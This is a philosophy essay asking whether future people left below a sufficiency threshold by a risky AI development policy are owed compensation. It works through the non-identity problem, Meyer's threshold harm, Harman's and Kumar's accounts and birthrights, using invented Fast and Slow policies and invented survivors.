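# Threshold and sufficientarian rights of future people as a basis for AI risk compensation

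## The claim and the problem it has to solve

Intergenerational justice is the part of moral and political philosophy that deals with what people living at one time owe to people living at another. One of its questions is whether anyone owes compensation to people left badly off by an earlier generation's actions. This question now arises for artificial intelligence, because the companies and governments that decide how quickly and cautiously to develop it may be exposing people not yet born to some chance of a catastrophe. The claim at issue is that somebody would owe those people compensation, because everyone has a right to a certain level of well-being and the decision brought them into existence below that level.

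Most people born long after the decision cannot truthfully complain that it made them worse off, because a different decision would have led to different people being born. Threshold accounts do not need that comparison, since their test is whether a person, whoever she turns out to be, falls below the threshold, the level that is enough. Sufficientarianism is the view that justice is chiefly concerned with everyone having enough. Its strong form gives people below the threshold absolute priority over people above it, while its weak form gives them extra weight that large gains to others can outweigh.

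### How a policy changes who is born

The difficulty starts from Parfit's (1984) argument in *The Non-Identity Problem*, an extract from his book *Reasons and Persons*, that you would never have existed if your parents had not conceived you within a month of when they did. A delay of a few seconds would almost certainly have meant a different sperm cell, but Parfit chose the longer interval so that people with rival theories of personal identity could all accept the claim.

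Large policies alter where a great many people work and whom they meet, and so who has children with whom, and when. The effect spreads because each child who would not otherwise have existed affects other lives in turn. Parfit thought it plausible that after one or two centuries, nobody living in a community would have been born if it had chosen a different policy. He asked how many of his readers could claim that they would have been born even if no one had invented railways or motor cars. Smaller programmes also affect who is born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* cites a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange may have led to more than a million babies, most of whom would very likely not exist without it.

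Parfit's best-known case is Depletion, in which a community must choose between using up certain resources and conserving them. If it depletes them, life will be slightly better for the next two centuries than under conservation, and then much worse for many centuries, though still worth living. The people who live in those later centuries would never have existed if the community had conserved. Depletion is not worse for them, because a life worth living is not worse for the person who lives it than never existing. Some philosophers think that causing a person to exist can benefit her, and on their view depletion is good for these people. On either view, the choice is worse for nobody who ever lives, yet the large fall in the quality of life seems an obvious reason against it. The non-identity problem is that an act that determines who exists cannot make those people worse off than they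 would otherwise have been, if their lives are worth living.

Distance in time does not cause the problem. Parfit also imagined someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. If leaving the glass does not affect who is born, the same child would have walked through the wood unhurt had the person buried it safely, so the careless act harms her in the ordinary way.

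### Two policies for AI

A hypothetical example shows how the problem applies to AI. Suppose a society must choose between a Fast and a Slow policy for developing AI. How well a life goes is measured on a scale where 0 is a life barely worth living and 50 is the threshold. The numbers in the table are invented and are not estimates of the risk from real systems.

| Policy | Likely outcome for future people | Bad outcome | Average, weighted by probability |
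|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 90% chance that they live at 80 | 10% chance of a collapse whose survivors live at 20 | 74 |
| Slow | 99% chance that they live at 70 | 1% chance that they live at 20 | 69.5 |

Fast has a better likely outcome and a better average, but it is ten times as likely to leave people at 20, which is 30 below the threshold. Anyone who cares only about averages would choose Fast, so an objection to it has to rest on something other than averages.

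The two policies produce different people, for the same reason that depletion and conservation do. Suppose that the society chooses Fast and the collapse comes. Mara, born some generations later, lives at 20. Under Slow most people would have lived at 70, but Mara would not have existed, so she has no level under Slow to compare with 20. Her life is hard but worth living, since 20 is above 0, so Fast has not given her something worse than never existing. A person suffers comparative harm when an agent's action makes her worse off than she would have been had the agent not acted. Mara has suffered no such harm, and neither has anyone else who owes their existence to Fast, including all the others at 20.

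The result has limits, and they matter more for AI than in Parfit's resources case. People already alive when the society chooses are the same people under either policy, and so are some of the children born soon afterwards. If the collapse came within twenty years, a large share of the survivors could truthfully make the ordinary complaint that Slow would have been better for them, and they would not need a threshold argument. The ordinary complaint fails only for people born later, who are a growing share of everyone affected.

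Someone conceived under Fast but before the collapse would have lived at 80 had things gone well. If a developer carelessly caused the collapse when she was six, that carelessness made her worse off, and she can complain about it. But she still has no comparative complaint about the earlier choice of Fast over Slow, because without that choice she would not exist.

Melinda Roberts argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* that a choice can still harm future people comparatively, because the problem often rests on a mistake about probability. Before the choice, any particular person has a minute chance of existing under either policy. It is therefore misleading to treat the bad policy as that person's only chance of life and the better policy as ruling it out. If the person's chances are about equally tiny under both, the policy that would give them a better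 life has the higher expected value for them, and choosing the other one harms them. Critics have disputed this, partly on the ground that such a small probability makes the harm too small to explain what is wrong with depletion. The argument also gives Mara no complaint in the invented example. Let *p* be her chance of existing, the same under both policies and in every outcome. Her expected well-being before the choice is then 74*p* under Fast and 69.5*p* under Slow, so on a plain expected-value reading Fast was the better bet for her too.

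### Compensation without a baseline

Ordinary compensation is meant to put a person where she would have been without the act. The sum due is a difference:

compensation = (well-being she would have had without the act) − (well-being she has)

If an act leaves someone at a welfare level of 40 when she would otherwise have been at 70, she is due 30. Mara is at 20, but she has no level to compare that with, because without the act she would never have existed. Some philosophers, including David Heyd, hold that a person's existence cannot be compared with her never existing, which makes the subtraction impossible. If we allow the comparison and set never existing at 0, the result is minus 20, which would mean that the act left Mara better off, so this calculation gives her no compensation either way.

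Philosophers met this difficulty in debates about historical injustice long before anyone raised it about AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* (Spring 2026 edition) discusses Robert, a descendant of people whom slavers kidnapped in Africa and took to America. Had the kidnapping never happened, his ancestors would have led other lives and he would not exist, so compensation cannot restore him to the position he would have occupied without the injustice.

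Courts face a version of this problem. In a wrongful life action, a child with a serious genetic disorder sues medical professionals who failed to warn the parents. A proper warning might have led the parents to have a different child, but it would not have cured this one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the problem, most courts have felt bound to reject the claim because negligence law requires a plaintiff whom the negligence made worse off.

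Parfit held that depletion is wrong without solving any of this. He gave up the idea that what is bad must be bad for someone, and suggested instead that if two outcomes would have the same number of people, the worse one is the one whose people have a lower quality of life. He knew that this principle was incomplete because it does not cover cases where the numbers differ, as they surely would after a collapse, and he looked for a wider principle to cover them. But even a complete principle of this kind would not be enough for compensation, because it would rank outcomes without giving any individual a claim against anyone.

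Theorists of rights have a vocabulary for this gap. Wenar and Cruft's entry on rights in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes duties that people owe to someone in particular from duties that they do not. A rich person who gives nothing to charity may act wrongly, even though she does not owe the donation to any particular poor person. Someone who breaks a promise wrongs the person she made it to, and wronging somebody calls, other things equal, for apology and compensation. An argument for compensating Mara therefore has to show that the choice of Fast wronged *her*, and it is not enough to show that a better world with other people in it was available.

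### Duties now, rights later

If the choice wrongs Mara, the most natural explanation is that it violates a right of hers. The well-known objection is that she did not exist when the society made its choice. Griffith, in *The Rights of Future Persons and the Ontology of Time* (2017), sets this out as a proof that future persons cannot bear rights, because they do not exist and whatever does not exist cannot bear rights. Richard De George thought this conclusion followed from the present tense of "to have". Wilfred Beckerman and Joanna Pasek accepted that a bomb timed to go off in two hundred years will harm many people but violate none of their rights, since those people did not exist when it was planted.

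Many readers will doubt the proof because of the bomb. The reply is to date the duty and the right separately. The bomber already has a duty not to plant the device. The victims exist later, when they have a right against serious injury and suffer that injury. Planting the device is part of what violates a right the victims acquire afterwards. Griffith defends this with eternalism, the view that past, present and future things are all equally real. It can also be defended with less metaphysics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intergenerational justice assumes that future people will have rights when they live, that their interests at that time will determine those rights, and that present acts can affect those interests. It follows that present acts can violate future rights, unless one insists that only rights existing today can limit what people do today. This simpler reply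 is probably enough for compensation, because Mara exists by the time she asks for anything.

Two smaller doubts are easier to answer. Future people can have rights without having a right to be born, because those rights apply only to people who do come to exist. And a duty to leave people the means of subsistence depends on their being human, so whoever has the duty need not know today who Mara will be.

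What rights a future person can have depends on what rights are for, and there are two main theories. Will theorists hold that a right gives its holder control over somebody else's duty. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the holder "a small scale sovereign", who can insist on the duty or waive it. Mara has no such control over people who died before her birth, so on this theory she has no rights against them. That would defeat the argument, but many philosophers reject the theory because it also denies rights to infants and to adults in a coma, who cannot control anyone's duty either. Interest theorists hold that rights serve to further their holders' interests. In Joseph Raz's version, a person has a right when some aspect of her well-being is a sufficient reason, other things equal, for holding others to be under a duty. Mara will have interests in food, shelter and security as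 strong as anyone's, and on this theory she can hold a right without being able to exercise it.

So the threshold argument needs the interest theory or something close to it, but that theory is not enough by itself. Herstein (2012) points out that the non-identity argument seems to defeat future people's rights on both theories. If Mara is better off existing, it is unclear which of her interests the choice of Fast set back. Herstein explores two kinds of interest that might answer this objection, and the relevant one here is what he calls a threshold interest. This would be an interest in not living below a certain level, and an act could frustrate it without leaving Mara worse off than she would have been. FitzPatrick (2007), in *Climate Change and the Rights of Future Generations*, likewise holds that future people's rights can bind present people despite the non-identity problem, though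 he thinks this requires revising some common assumptions about justice and rights.

An interest in something is also not enough to give a person a right to it. In an example from Wenar and Cruft's entry, you may have a powerful interest in the lottery paying out on your spouse's winning ticket, but your spouse has the right to the money. Similarly, Mara's strong interest in a world where AI had gone well does not by itself give her a right to such a world.

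### The argument in six premises

The case for compensation can now be set out in order.

1. Future people will hold rights, and acts done now can violate them.
2. Bringing a person into existence below a certain threshold, or causing her to live below it, wrongs her, even if she would not otherwise have existed.
3. The threshold has a certain content, which covers what an AI catastrophe would take away and perhaps also safety from the danger itself.
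4. The risk that AI developers impose on future people breaches that threshold.
5. A breach calls for compensation.
6. Some identifiable person, company or state owes it.

If all six premises are true, somebody owes compensation to at least some future people. Philosophers developed the ideas behind premises 1, 2 and 5 in work on resource use, climate change, procreation and slavery. No published work appears to combine all six premises and apply them to AI. The parts of premises 3, 4 and 6 that concern AI are inferences from the older work, and a reader can accept that work and still reject the inferences.

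Premise 2 replaces comparative harm with threshold harm, which people suffer when they are caused to exist or live below a level of well-being that others owe them. This premise covers less than people often want from a theory of obligations to the future. Parfit described a milder version of his case, Lesser Depletion, in which the later people are worse off than their counterparts under conservation but still much better off than the generation that used up the resources. He thought no plausible theory of rights could give them a claim to more. The same applies to the people who live at 70 under Slow when others could have lived at 80 under Fast, and it would apply to the survivors of a collapse that left everyone at 55. The premise also doesn't cover extinction, which would wrong the people it killed but leave nobody to be born below the threshold. The invented collapse has survivors for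 this reason.

Premise 4 has two readings, which lead to very different amounts of compensation. On the narrow reading, a breach occurs only if the collapse happens, and the claimants are people like Mara. On the wide reading, a 10% chance of collapse is itself a breach, so even people who end up at 80 have a claim, because someone put the conditions they were born into at risk. Compensation would then be due in the nine cases out of ten where Fast goes well, which is also where a developer is most likely to have the money to pay. The wide reading is much harder to defend, because it treats people living far above the threshold as though they had fallen below it.

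Even the narrow reading needs premise 2, and Parfit's doubts about rights apply most strongly to that premise. When the society chose between Fast and Slow, no available policy would have produced Mara at 50. If she had a right to live at 50, nobody could have fulfilled it, because the only alternative was Slow, and under Slow she would not have existed. Parfit added that a person who is glad to be alive might waive such a right. He did not think this disposed of every appeal to rights, since not everyone would waive, but he concluded that rights could not wholly solve the problem. A defender of premise 2 has to explain how a choice can wrong Mara when no alternative would have been better for her.

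## Harm as falling below a threshold

Mara, the invented survivor who lives at level 20 after the Fast policy ends in collapse, would not have existed under Slow. The philosopher Lukas Meyer holds that an agent can still harm someone in her position by causing her to be in a bad enough state, even if she would never have been in a better one. *Threshold Conceptions of Harm and Non-Identity* (2023) calls this one of the dominant ways around the non-identity problem.

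### Meyer's four formulas

Meyer's entry on intergenerational justice in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out four formulas, each giving a necessary condition for an action to harm someone at a later time.

- Diachronic harm: the agent causes the person to be worse off at the later time than she was before the action.
- Comparative harm, which Meyer calls "subjunctive-historical": the agent causes the person to be worse off at the later time than she would have been then if he had not acted with respect to her at all.
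- Threshold harm: the agent causes the person to come into existence below the threshold, or causes someone who already exists to be below it. In addition, she would not be in this harmed state if he had not acted with respect to her at all. Finally, if he cannot avoid causing harm of this kind, he fails to minimise it.
- Disjunctive harm: the conditions for either comparative harm or threshold harm hold.

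All four cover inaction as well as action, and allowing as well as causing, so a government that let developers take the risk could satisfy them too.

The formulas give different results for a second invented survivor, Tomas. He was already alive, and living at 60, when the society chose Fast. He is now at 20, like Mara, but under Slow he would have been at 70.

| Formula | Mara, born generations after the choice | Tomas, alive at the choice |
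|---|---|---|
| Diachronic | Not met, as she had no level before the choice | Met, as he fell from 60 to 20 |
| Comparative | Not met, as she has no level without the choice | Met, as he is at 20 instead of 70 |
| Threshold | Met, as she is 30 below the threshold | Met, for the same reason |
| Disjunctive | Met through threshold harm only | Met through both kinds of harm |

Using Slow as the baseline for Tomas is a simplification. Meyer compares a person's level with what it would have been if the agent had left that person alone, but a society that must choose some AI policy cannot leave anyone alone. The simplification matters little here because Tomas has lost a great deal on any sensible baseline.

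The table shows only which formulas allow for harm, because each states a necessary condition, and someone who meets it might still be unharmed. To claim compensation, Mara needs a sufficient condition. Meyer and Roser offer one in *Enough for the Future*, where an action harms a person if she falls below the threshold as a consequence of it. But their version omits two clauses of the encyclopedia formula, about what would have happened without the agent and about minimising harm. Anyone who keeps those clauses has to add that all the conditions together are sufficient. That seems a natural addition, but it is an extra claim, and premise 2 depends on it.

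### What each clause does

Meyer compares how well off Mara is with a threshold instead of with another life she might have led. He complains on her behalf that she is worse off than she ought to be. Meyer and Roser base the threshold on a general duty not to cause people to be worse off than they ought to be. In Meyer's version, this duty gives people a reason not to create someone who would fall below the threshold, but no reason to create someone who would be above it.

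Mara also meets the requirement that she would not be in the harmed state without the agent's action. If the society had not chosen Fast, she would not have been at 20, because she would not have existed. This doesn't mean that never existing would have been better for her. The requirement excludes people whose low level does not depend on the agent's action, such as someone whose inherited illness would have kept her at 20 under either policy.

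The phrase "the harmed state" is ambiguous, though. Suppose a charity finds some survivors at 10 and raises them to 30, which is still below the threshold. If the phrase refers to a particular level, the charity may have harmed them, because they would not be at 30 without the charity. The phrase must therefore refer to being below the threshold at all. On this reading, the charity has not harmed the survivors, because they were already below the threshold, but a developer who pushes someone from 40 down to 20 doesn't cause threshold harm either. The diachronic, comparative and disjunctive formulas all count the developer's act as harm.

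Competition between developers raises another problem. Suppose that if one company had not caused the collapse, a rival would have caused the same one a month later. Tomas would then have been at 20 anyway, so the first company has not harmed him on either the comparative or the threshold formula. But it may still have harmed Mara on the threshold formula, because a month's delay would have changed who was born and she would not have existed. It is hard to believe that people born long after the collapse have a complaint against the company while those who lived through it have none. Williams and Harris (2014), in *What is the harm in harmful conception?*, list such pre-emptive harms among the known difficulties for comparative accounts. Meyer's threshold formula has the same difficulty because it still depends on what would have happened without the agent.

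The clause about minimising matters only if the agent could not avoid causing harm of this kind. The society in the example could not avoid the risk of such harm, since even Slow carries a 1% chance of collapse. But Fast makes collapse ten times as likely, so a society that chose Fast did not minimise the danger, and Mara's case meets the clause. If the society had chosen Slow and collapse had happened anyway, the survivors would also be at 20, but on Meyer's formula the society would not have harmed them, because it would have taken the safest course available.

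This result is attractive because it is hard to see what more the society could have done for those survivors, but it fits poorly with the rest of Meyer's approach. He wants to identify harm without considering how well off other people would have been if the agent had chosen differently. Yet whether Fast failed to minimise harm depends on how people would have fared under Slow, and those born generations later under Slow would all have been different people from those born under Fast.

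### Harman's account

Elizabeth Harman defends a non-comparative account of harm that does not depend on a person's overall level of well-being. In *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?* (2004), she imagines a society that adopts a more convenient policy on radioactive waste. The waste later causes deformities in babies, burns from acid rain and early deaths from cancer, among people who would not have existed under the old policy. Harman holds that the policy harms these people because it causes them pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity. She measures these against a healthy bodily state, which includes a normal lifespan. A person can fall short of this state in one respect even if her life goes well overall.

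The two accounts therefore differ on some cases. If the collapse left a survivor at 55 with a chronic disease, Harman would say it had harmed her, but on Meyer's threshold formula it would not have. They also differ on parents' choices. Harman thinks that a woman who conceives a deaf child, when she could have had a hearing child by waiting two months, harms the deaf child. Meyer and Roser consider a woman who could avoid having a child with a slight handicap by having three months of treatment before conceiving. They think she does not owe it to that child to wait if the child will be above the threshold, though other people's interests may give her a reason to.

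Harman still has to explain why the good things in a life worth living don't justify the harm. She argues that a benefit to the person harmed, even one larger than the harm, does not by itself justify it. In one of her examples, the Nazis imprisoned a man in a concentration camp, and his life went better overall because the experience deepened his character and his understanding of life. He does not wish it had never happened, but the Nazis still harmed him, and what they did was plainly impermissible. If that is right, Mara can be glad to be alive and still have a complaint.

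In *Harming as Causing Harm* (2009), Harman adds a rule for people who would not have existed without the harmful action. The benefits to such a person cannot count in favour of the action if somebody else would have received similar benefits without it. Under Slow, other people would have had lives at least as good as Mara's, so by this rule the good in her life does not count in favour of Fast.

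Harman's account fits Fast less well in two other respects. In the waste cases, the society knows that people will fall ill, whereas Fast brings only a 10% chance of collapse. And nobody choosing between Fast and Slow could know which would lead to more people. Harman addresses this uncertainty by proposing that you should not do something if you should be about 50% confident that you are in a situation where it would be wrong. That seems too simple as a general guide, because it ignores how much might be lost by not acting.

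Harman also considers an objection adapted from Matthew Hanser. A surgeon removes some of the fatty film covering a nearly blind patient's retina, which leaves him with a milder impairment. The surgeon has caused the patient to be in a bad state, but surely has not harmed him. Harman replies that the surgeon caused the milder impairment without causing the patient to be impaired, since he was impaired already. But an angry man who hits someone with a broken bottle and worsens his already poor eyesight has not caused him to be impaired either. To count this as harm, Harman suggests that one also harms someone by worsening a bad condition. This brings back a comparison, so her view becomes a mixture much like Meyer's disjunctive formula.

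Gardner's *A Deontological Approach to Future Consequences* offers a way to avoid weighing Mara's life against her hardship. Harman assumes that an action causes whatever would not have happened without it, so Fast causes both the good and the bad in Mara's life. Gardner rejects this assumption. Her main example is a useful technology with a chemical by-product that people can store safely for only two hundred years. The by-product then leaks and causes cancer in people who would not have existed if nobody had used the technology. Gardner compares this to lighting a match. Striking the match causes the flame, while the oxygen in the room is only a condition of it. Similarly, she argues, using the technology causes the cancer but is only a condition of the victims' existence. She holds that benefits an action does not cause cannot justify the harm it does cause.

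On this view, Fast caused Mara's hardship but did not cause her to exist, so it gave her no benefit to weigh against the harm. Gardner's account also needs no threshold, since a state harms you if you would be better off in some respect existing without it. If she is right, some future people would have a complaint about harm even if premise 2 were false. But the argument then depends on the distinction between causes and conditions, which Gardner illustrates with examples but does not define in the chapter.

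### A theft that leaves its victim rich

Meyer raises an objection to his own threshold formula. A thief steals a new convertible from the garage of a mansion while its wealthy owner is away. Almost anyone would say that the thief has harmed the owner, but the threshold formula implies that he has not, because the owner remains far above any plausible threshold.

One reply is to keep the threshold formula and add a separate duty not to lower anyone's well-being, however high it already is. Meyer thinks the disjunctive formula is simpler, because under it the theft is an ordinary comparative harm. He and Roser likewise propose using the comparative notion wherever it applies and the threshold notion for people whose existence depends on the choice.

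This covers the theft, and people alive today whom a collapse would take from 90 to 60. It does not cover someone born later who lives at 60 when other people could have lived at 80 instead, since she has neither kind of complaint. A sufficientarian will accept this result, but it means that, of two people at the same level after the same disaster, one can count as harmed and the other not.

### Whether this only changes the meaning of "harm"

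Meyer joins two different conditions with an "or", which may suggest that he has kept the word "harm" only by redefining it. In *What Is Intergenerational Justice?* (2023), Axel Gosseries calls the move to threshold harm the "new grammar" strategy and rejects it. According to Unruh's *On Axel Gosseries's What Is Intergenerational Justice?* (2024), Gosseries objects that the strategy is incompatible with every view of distributive justice except sufficientarianism. For example, a society might choose between two policies that would both leave everyone above the threshold, but one would leave them very well off and the other only moderately so. If justice requires making the worst-off people as well off as possible, choosing the second policy is unjust. But it causes nobody threshold harm, so a theory that ties injustice to threshold harm cannot explain why it is unjust.

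Gosseries prefers to separate justice from harm, so that a policy can be unjust to future people without harming them. Unruh thinks he gives up on the new grammar too soon. She suggests that if being below the threshold is a harm, then being above it can count as a benefit, and a society can distribute benefits unjustly even when it harms nobody. Her suggestion helps when some people are far above the threshold and others only just above it. It is less clear that it helps with the two policies just described, because everybody gets the same moderate benefit under the second one. The injustice would have to lie in giving everyone less than other people could have had, which brings back the non-identity problem.

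Gosseries's objection barely weakens the case for compensating Mara, which claims only that people should have enough. Williams and Harris address the separate suspicion about redefinition, answering a version of it from the bioethicist Anna Smajdor, who argued that nobody can harm a child merely by conceiving her, however badly the child will suffer. They reply that Smajdor assumes a comparative account, and that another account isn't faulty just because it differs from that one. Their reply is fair, especially as the comparative account has difficulties of its own. It still has defenders, however, and *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) responds to five objections to it, including the non-identity problem.

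This reply removes only part of the suspicion. In Meyer's account the threshold is the level that others owe a person, so saying that Mara has suffered threshold harm already assumes that somebody owed her more than 20. A defender of premise 2 therefore still has to show why anyone owed her more, given that nobody could have provided it. Harman is better placed, because disease and early death are bad for people whatever anyone owes them, but she must then show that causing these things wrongs someone who would not otherwise have existed.

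### When every option leaves someone below

Meyer's clause about minimising harm covers choices in which somebody will be below the threshold whatever the agent does. His formula includes no measure of harm, and sufficientarians disagree about which to use. The headcount principle is to bring as many people as possible up to the threshold. If the threshold is 50, this favours lifting ten people from 49 to 50 over lifting one person from 5 to 45. The min-deprivation principle is to raise the total well-being of people below the threshold as much as possible. This favours giving one point each to eleven people at 45 over giving ten points to one person at 5. Meyer objects that following either principle will often mean sacrificing the worst off for people who are less badly off. He would give a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is.

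The measure matters for AI because many people may be below the threshold without any collapse. Suppose we change the example so that Slow leaves four people in ten at 40, for want of a medicine that Fast would have brought. Leaving aside Slow's 1% chance of collapse, we can work out the average shortfall, which is how far people are below the threshold:

Slow: 0.4 × 10 = 4

Fast: 0.1 × 30 = 3

By this measure Fast does less harm, so on Meyer's formula Mara has no complaint. But if we square each shortfall first, being far below the threshold counts for much more than being slightly below it. Slow then scores 40 (0.4 × 100) and Fast scores 90 (0.1 × 900), so the society should have chosen Slow and Mara has a complaint, even though her own life is the same in both calculations.

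Harman describes such cases differently. In one version of her waste example, people several generations from now will suffer from radiation unless everyone stops having children and lets humanity die out. She thinks that going on having children would be permissible, because the alternative is tragic enough to justify the harm, but that it would still be harm. On Meyer's formula, an agent who does as little harm as he can has not harmed anyone. Harman's description seems better for a theory of compensation, because it lets us say that a society was right to choose Fast and still ask whether it owes something to the people who ended up at 20.

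### Whether existing people have the stronger complaint

Parfit compared two medical programmes when there is money for only one. Pregnancy testing would identify fetuses with a rare condition so that doctors could treat them. Preconception testing would identify women who would pass on the condition, and doctors would tell them to postpone conception for at least two months while they had a harmless treatment. Each programme would prevent the same number of cases of the same handicap (1,000 in Harman's telling). Pregnancy testing would cure children who will exist in any case, while preconception testing would lead to different children being born. Parfit's no-difference view is that this difference is irrelevant and the two programmes are equally worthwhile.

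The threshold formula fits Parfit's view. If the handicap is severe enough to put the children below the threshold, cancelling either programme causes the same harm. The disjunctive formula may not fit it, because cancelling pregnancy testing also causes comparative harm to children who would otherwise have been healthy. Meyer suggests that an objection based on both kinds of harm is presumably stronger than one based on a single kind. Someone could accept the disjunctive formula and deny this, and Meyer leaves the question to future research.

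Harman rejects Parfit's verdict. She counts two "strikes" against harming someone who would have existed anyway: the action causes bad things for him, and it prevents him from existing without them. If the person would not have existed without the action, only the first strike applies. Harman therefore thinks pregnancy testing prevents the worse harm, although she does not think the difference is large.

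Tomas and Mara differ in the same way as the two groups of children. The same collapse left both of them at 20, but Tomas also lost the life at 70 that he would have had. If this extra complaint counts, he has a stronger case, and a fund that could not pay everyone would have a reason to pay him first. That may be acceptable, since Tomas lost something that Mara never had a chance of having.

The effect on policy is harder to accept. Unruh imagines a choice between two similarly risky energy policies. One would endanger people this century who will exist whichever policy is chosen. The other would be safe for a hundred years and then endanger people whose identities depend on the choice. Unruh uses the case against Gosseries, who would have to say that both policies are unjust but only the first also involves harm. The disjunctive formula has a similar consequence if an objection is stronger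 when both kinds of harm are present. A developer who could put off a danger from the next few decades for 150 years would have a reason to do so, even if just as many people would end up at 20. Unruh points out that such reasoning might justify giving less weight to the well-being of future generations in general.

How serious this is depends on how much the extra complaint weighs. If the difference is as small as Harman thinks, a moderately larger number of victims would outweigh it, and a collapse that lasted for centuries would affect many more people born after the choice than people alive when it was made. Someone who wants no difference can keep the threshold formula and drop the comparative one. But on that view, the thief has not harmed the rich man, and a collapse that takes somebody alive today from 90 to 60 has not harmed her.

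## A right not to be born into inadequate conditions

Someone unconvinced by the threshold account of harm can still argue that the choice of Fast wronged Mara, the invented survivor who lives at 20. They can say it violated a right of hers, whether or not it harmed her. People can violate a right without leaving its holder worse off. A landlord who lets himself into a tenant's flat while she is away violates her privacy, even if he turns off a tap that would have flooded the place.

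### Birthrights

The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg called such rights birthrights. A newborn has interests in health and growth, and other people can destroy the conditions for satisfying those interests before the child is born. In *Harm to Others* (1984), Feinberg held that nobody should bring a child into the world without securing some very minimal conditions of well-being for it, and that anyone who does so wrongs the child.

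Feinberg set this minimum too low to help Mara, whose life is worth living. He thought a child could complain about being born only if her life was so bad that it would be rational to prefer never existing. In *Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming* (1986), he considered a woman who conceives a handicapped child when she could have had a healthy one by waiting. If the child's life is worth living, he thought, the mother has needlessly added something bad to the world but has not violated the child's rights.

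Other philosophers put the minimum higher. Bonnie Steinbock and Ron McClamrock argued in *When Is Birth Unfair to the Child?* (1994) that people should try not to have children unless they can offer them a decent minimum, which is more than a life barely worth living. David Archard, in *Wrongful Life* (2004), also defended a minimum above that level and connected it to the rights every child has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Stuart Mill held as early as 1859 that nobody should create a person without "at least the ordinary chances of a desirable existence".

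It is easy to confuse this right with a right to be created. The right is conditional: if a person comes to exist, others owe her adequate conditions. The matching duty is:

do not bring it about that (a person exists *and* her conditions are inadequate)

People can fulfill this duty by providing adequate conditions or by not creating anyone. A couple who decide against having children do not violate anyone's right, because the child they might have had never exists. If they intend to have a child, they have to consider how that child will live. This fits the common belief that people have no duty to have a child just because the child would be happy, but do have a duty not to have a child who would be miserable.

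But the minimum cannot be too high. Seana Shiffrin and David Benatar have argued that causing someone to exist always does her some nontrivial harm. If adequate conditions meant a life without such harm, every parent would have violated a child's rights. A defender of the right therefore needs a minimum that ordinary parents can meet for their children but that Mara's life falls below.

### Wronging someone who ends up better off

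In *The Non-Identity Problem* (1986), James Woodward used an airline ticket to show that someone can benefit from the violation of his own right. An airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and kills everyone on board, so the refusal saves his life, but the airline has still wronged him. Woodward argues that people have specific interests, such as an interest in not suffering racial discrimination, which are not just parts of a general interest in having a good life. A gain in overall well-being therefore doesn't cancel the violation. On this view, Fast could have violated Mara's specific interest in food or physical security even if her life is good on the whole.

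The example helps Mara less than it seems to. The airline had no reason to think that turning the man away would benefit him, so his survival was luck. More importantly, the airline could have respected his right by selling him a ticket. Nobody could have respected Mara's right by choosing Slow and giving her a better life, because she would never have existed if Slow had been chosen.

### Kumar's account

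In *Risking Future Generations*, Kumar (2018) tries to explain the wrong without relying on which particular people will exist. He discusses Parfit's Risky Policy, in which a community buries nuclear waste to live slightly better for a century. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that gives thousands of people an incurable disease, which kills them at about 40. Their lives are worth living, and they would not have existed under the safer policy.

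Kumar relies on contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that we owe it to each other to follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Because these principles are general, we test them by asking what anyone in a certain position, which Kumar calls a standpoint, would typically have reason to want, rather than what one particular person would want. People who will live many centuries from now have a strong reason not to want to die at 40. Kumar weights that reason by the likelihood of the disaster and compares it with other people's reasons for wanting the policy. A slightly higher standard of living for a few generations does not outweigh that reason, so the community acts impermissibly and wrongs whoever later occupies the standpoint.

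Kumar argues that the policy put these people at risk even though they could not have lived without it, because risk always depends on a general description of a person and on what the agent could know. Suppose doctors tell a couple to take a drug for six months before conceiving because their child might otherwise have severe birth defects. The couple ignores the advice and the child is healthy. They still put their child at risk, even if we later discover that this child never carried the relevant mutation.

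Kumar thinks that a speeding driver who narrowly misses a parent and child wrongs them both, and that the Risky Policy would wrong later people even if the earthquake never came. By the same reasoning, Fast could wrong people who end up living at 80. But he allows that harm may affect what the wrongdoer owes as redress, so these people could have a complaint without being owed much money.

Applying the account to Fast and Slow is harder than applying it to nuclear waste. In the Risky Policy, one group gets a small benefit and another bears the danger. Under Fast, future people bear the danger but also get most of the benefit. Their average is higher than under Slow (74 against 69.5), so from their own standpoint they seem to have reason to welcome Fast. They have reason to reject it only if being below the threshold counts for more than being above it. Suppose each point below 50 counts *w*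 times as much as a point above it. The average shortfall is 3 under Fast and 0.3 under Slow, so the adjusted scores are:

Fast: 74 − 3(*w* − 1)

Slow: 69.5 − 0.3(*w* − 1)

Slow scores higher if *w* is more than about 2.7. Kumar does not propose such a weight, and his theory doesn't have to add scores. But the calculation shows that appealing to standpoints does not by itself rule out Fast.

Corey Katz raises a deeper objection in *Contractualism, Person-Affecting Wrongness and the Non-identity Problem* (2018). He agrees that reasoning about general principles avoids the non-identity problem, but thinks this shows only that the act is impersonally wrong. To show that it wrongs a particular person, we have to ask whether the agent could justify it to that person. Mara owes her existence to Fast, which gives her a reason to accept it that is missing from the general description of her standpoint.

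Kumar leaves this reason out because he assumes that an interest in existing does not belong in a standpoint. The airline case gives him some support, since the man still has a complaint after he learns that the refusal saved his life. But a reader who thinks Mara's existence is too important to leave out will agree with Katz. Whether Mara can claim compensation depends on who is right, because an impersonal wrong gives her no claim against anyone.

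### A right that nobody could have fulfilled

Parfit's example of an unfulfillable right is that of Jane, who has an inherited disease that will kill her at about 40. Any child of hers would have it too, but would still have a life well worth living. If everyone has a right to a full lifespan, nobody could fulfil that right for Jane's child, so one might conclude that Jane cannot violate it.

Parfit saw that the objection to Jane could also be that it is wrong to cause someone to exist with a right that cannot be fulfilled. Someone who borrows money he knows he can never repay cannot respect the lender's right when the loan falls due, but he could have avoided borrowing. Likewise, the society could have avoided creating people whose rights it could not fulfil. The comparison is imperfect because the lender would have kept his money without the loan, whereas avoiding the violation of Mara's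 right would have meant that she never lived. David Heyd thinks this difference matters. Meyer, in his encyclopedia entry, holds that a person can have a legitimate complaint even if she could never have existed without it.

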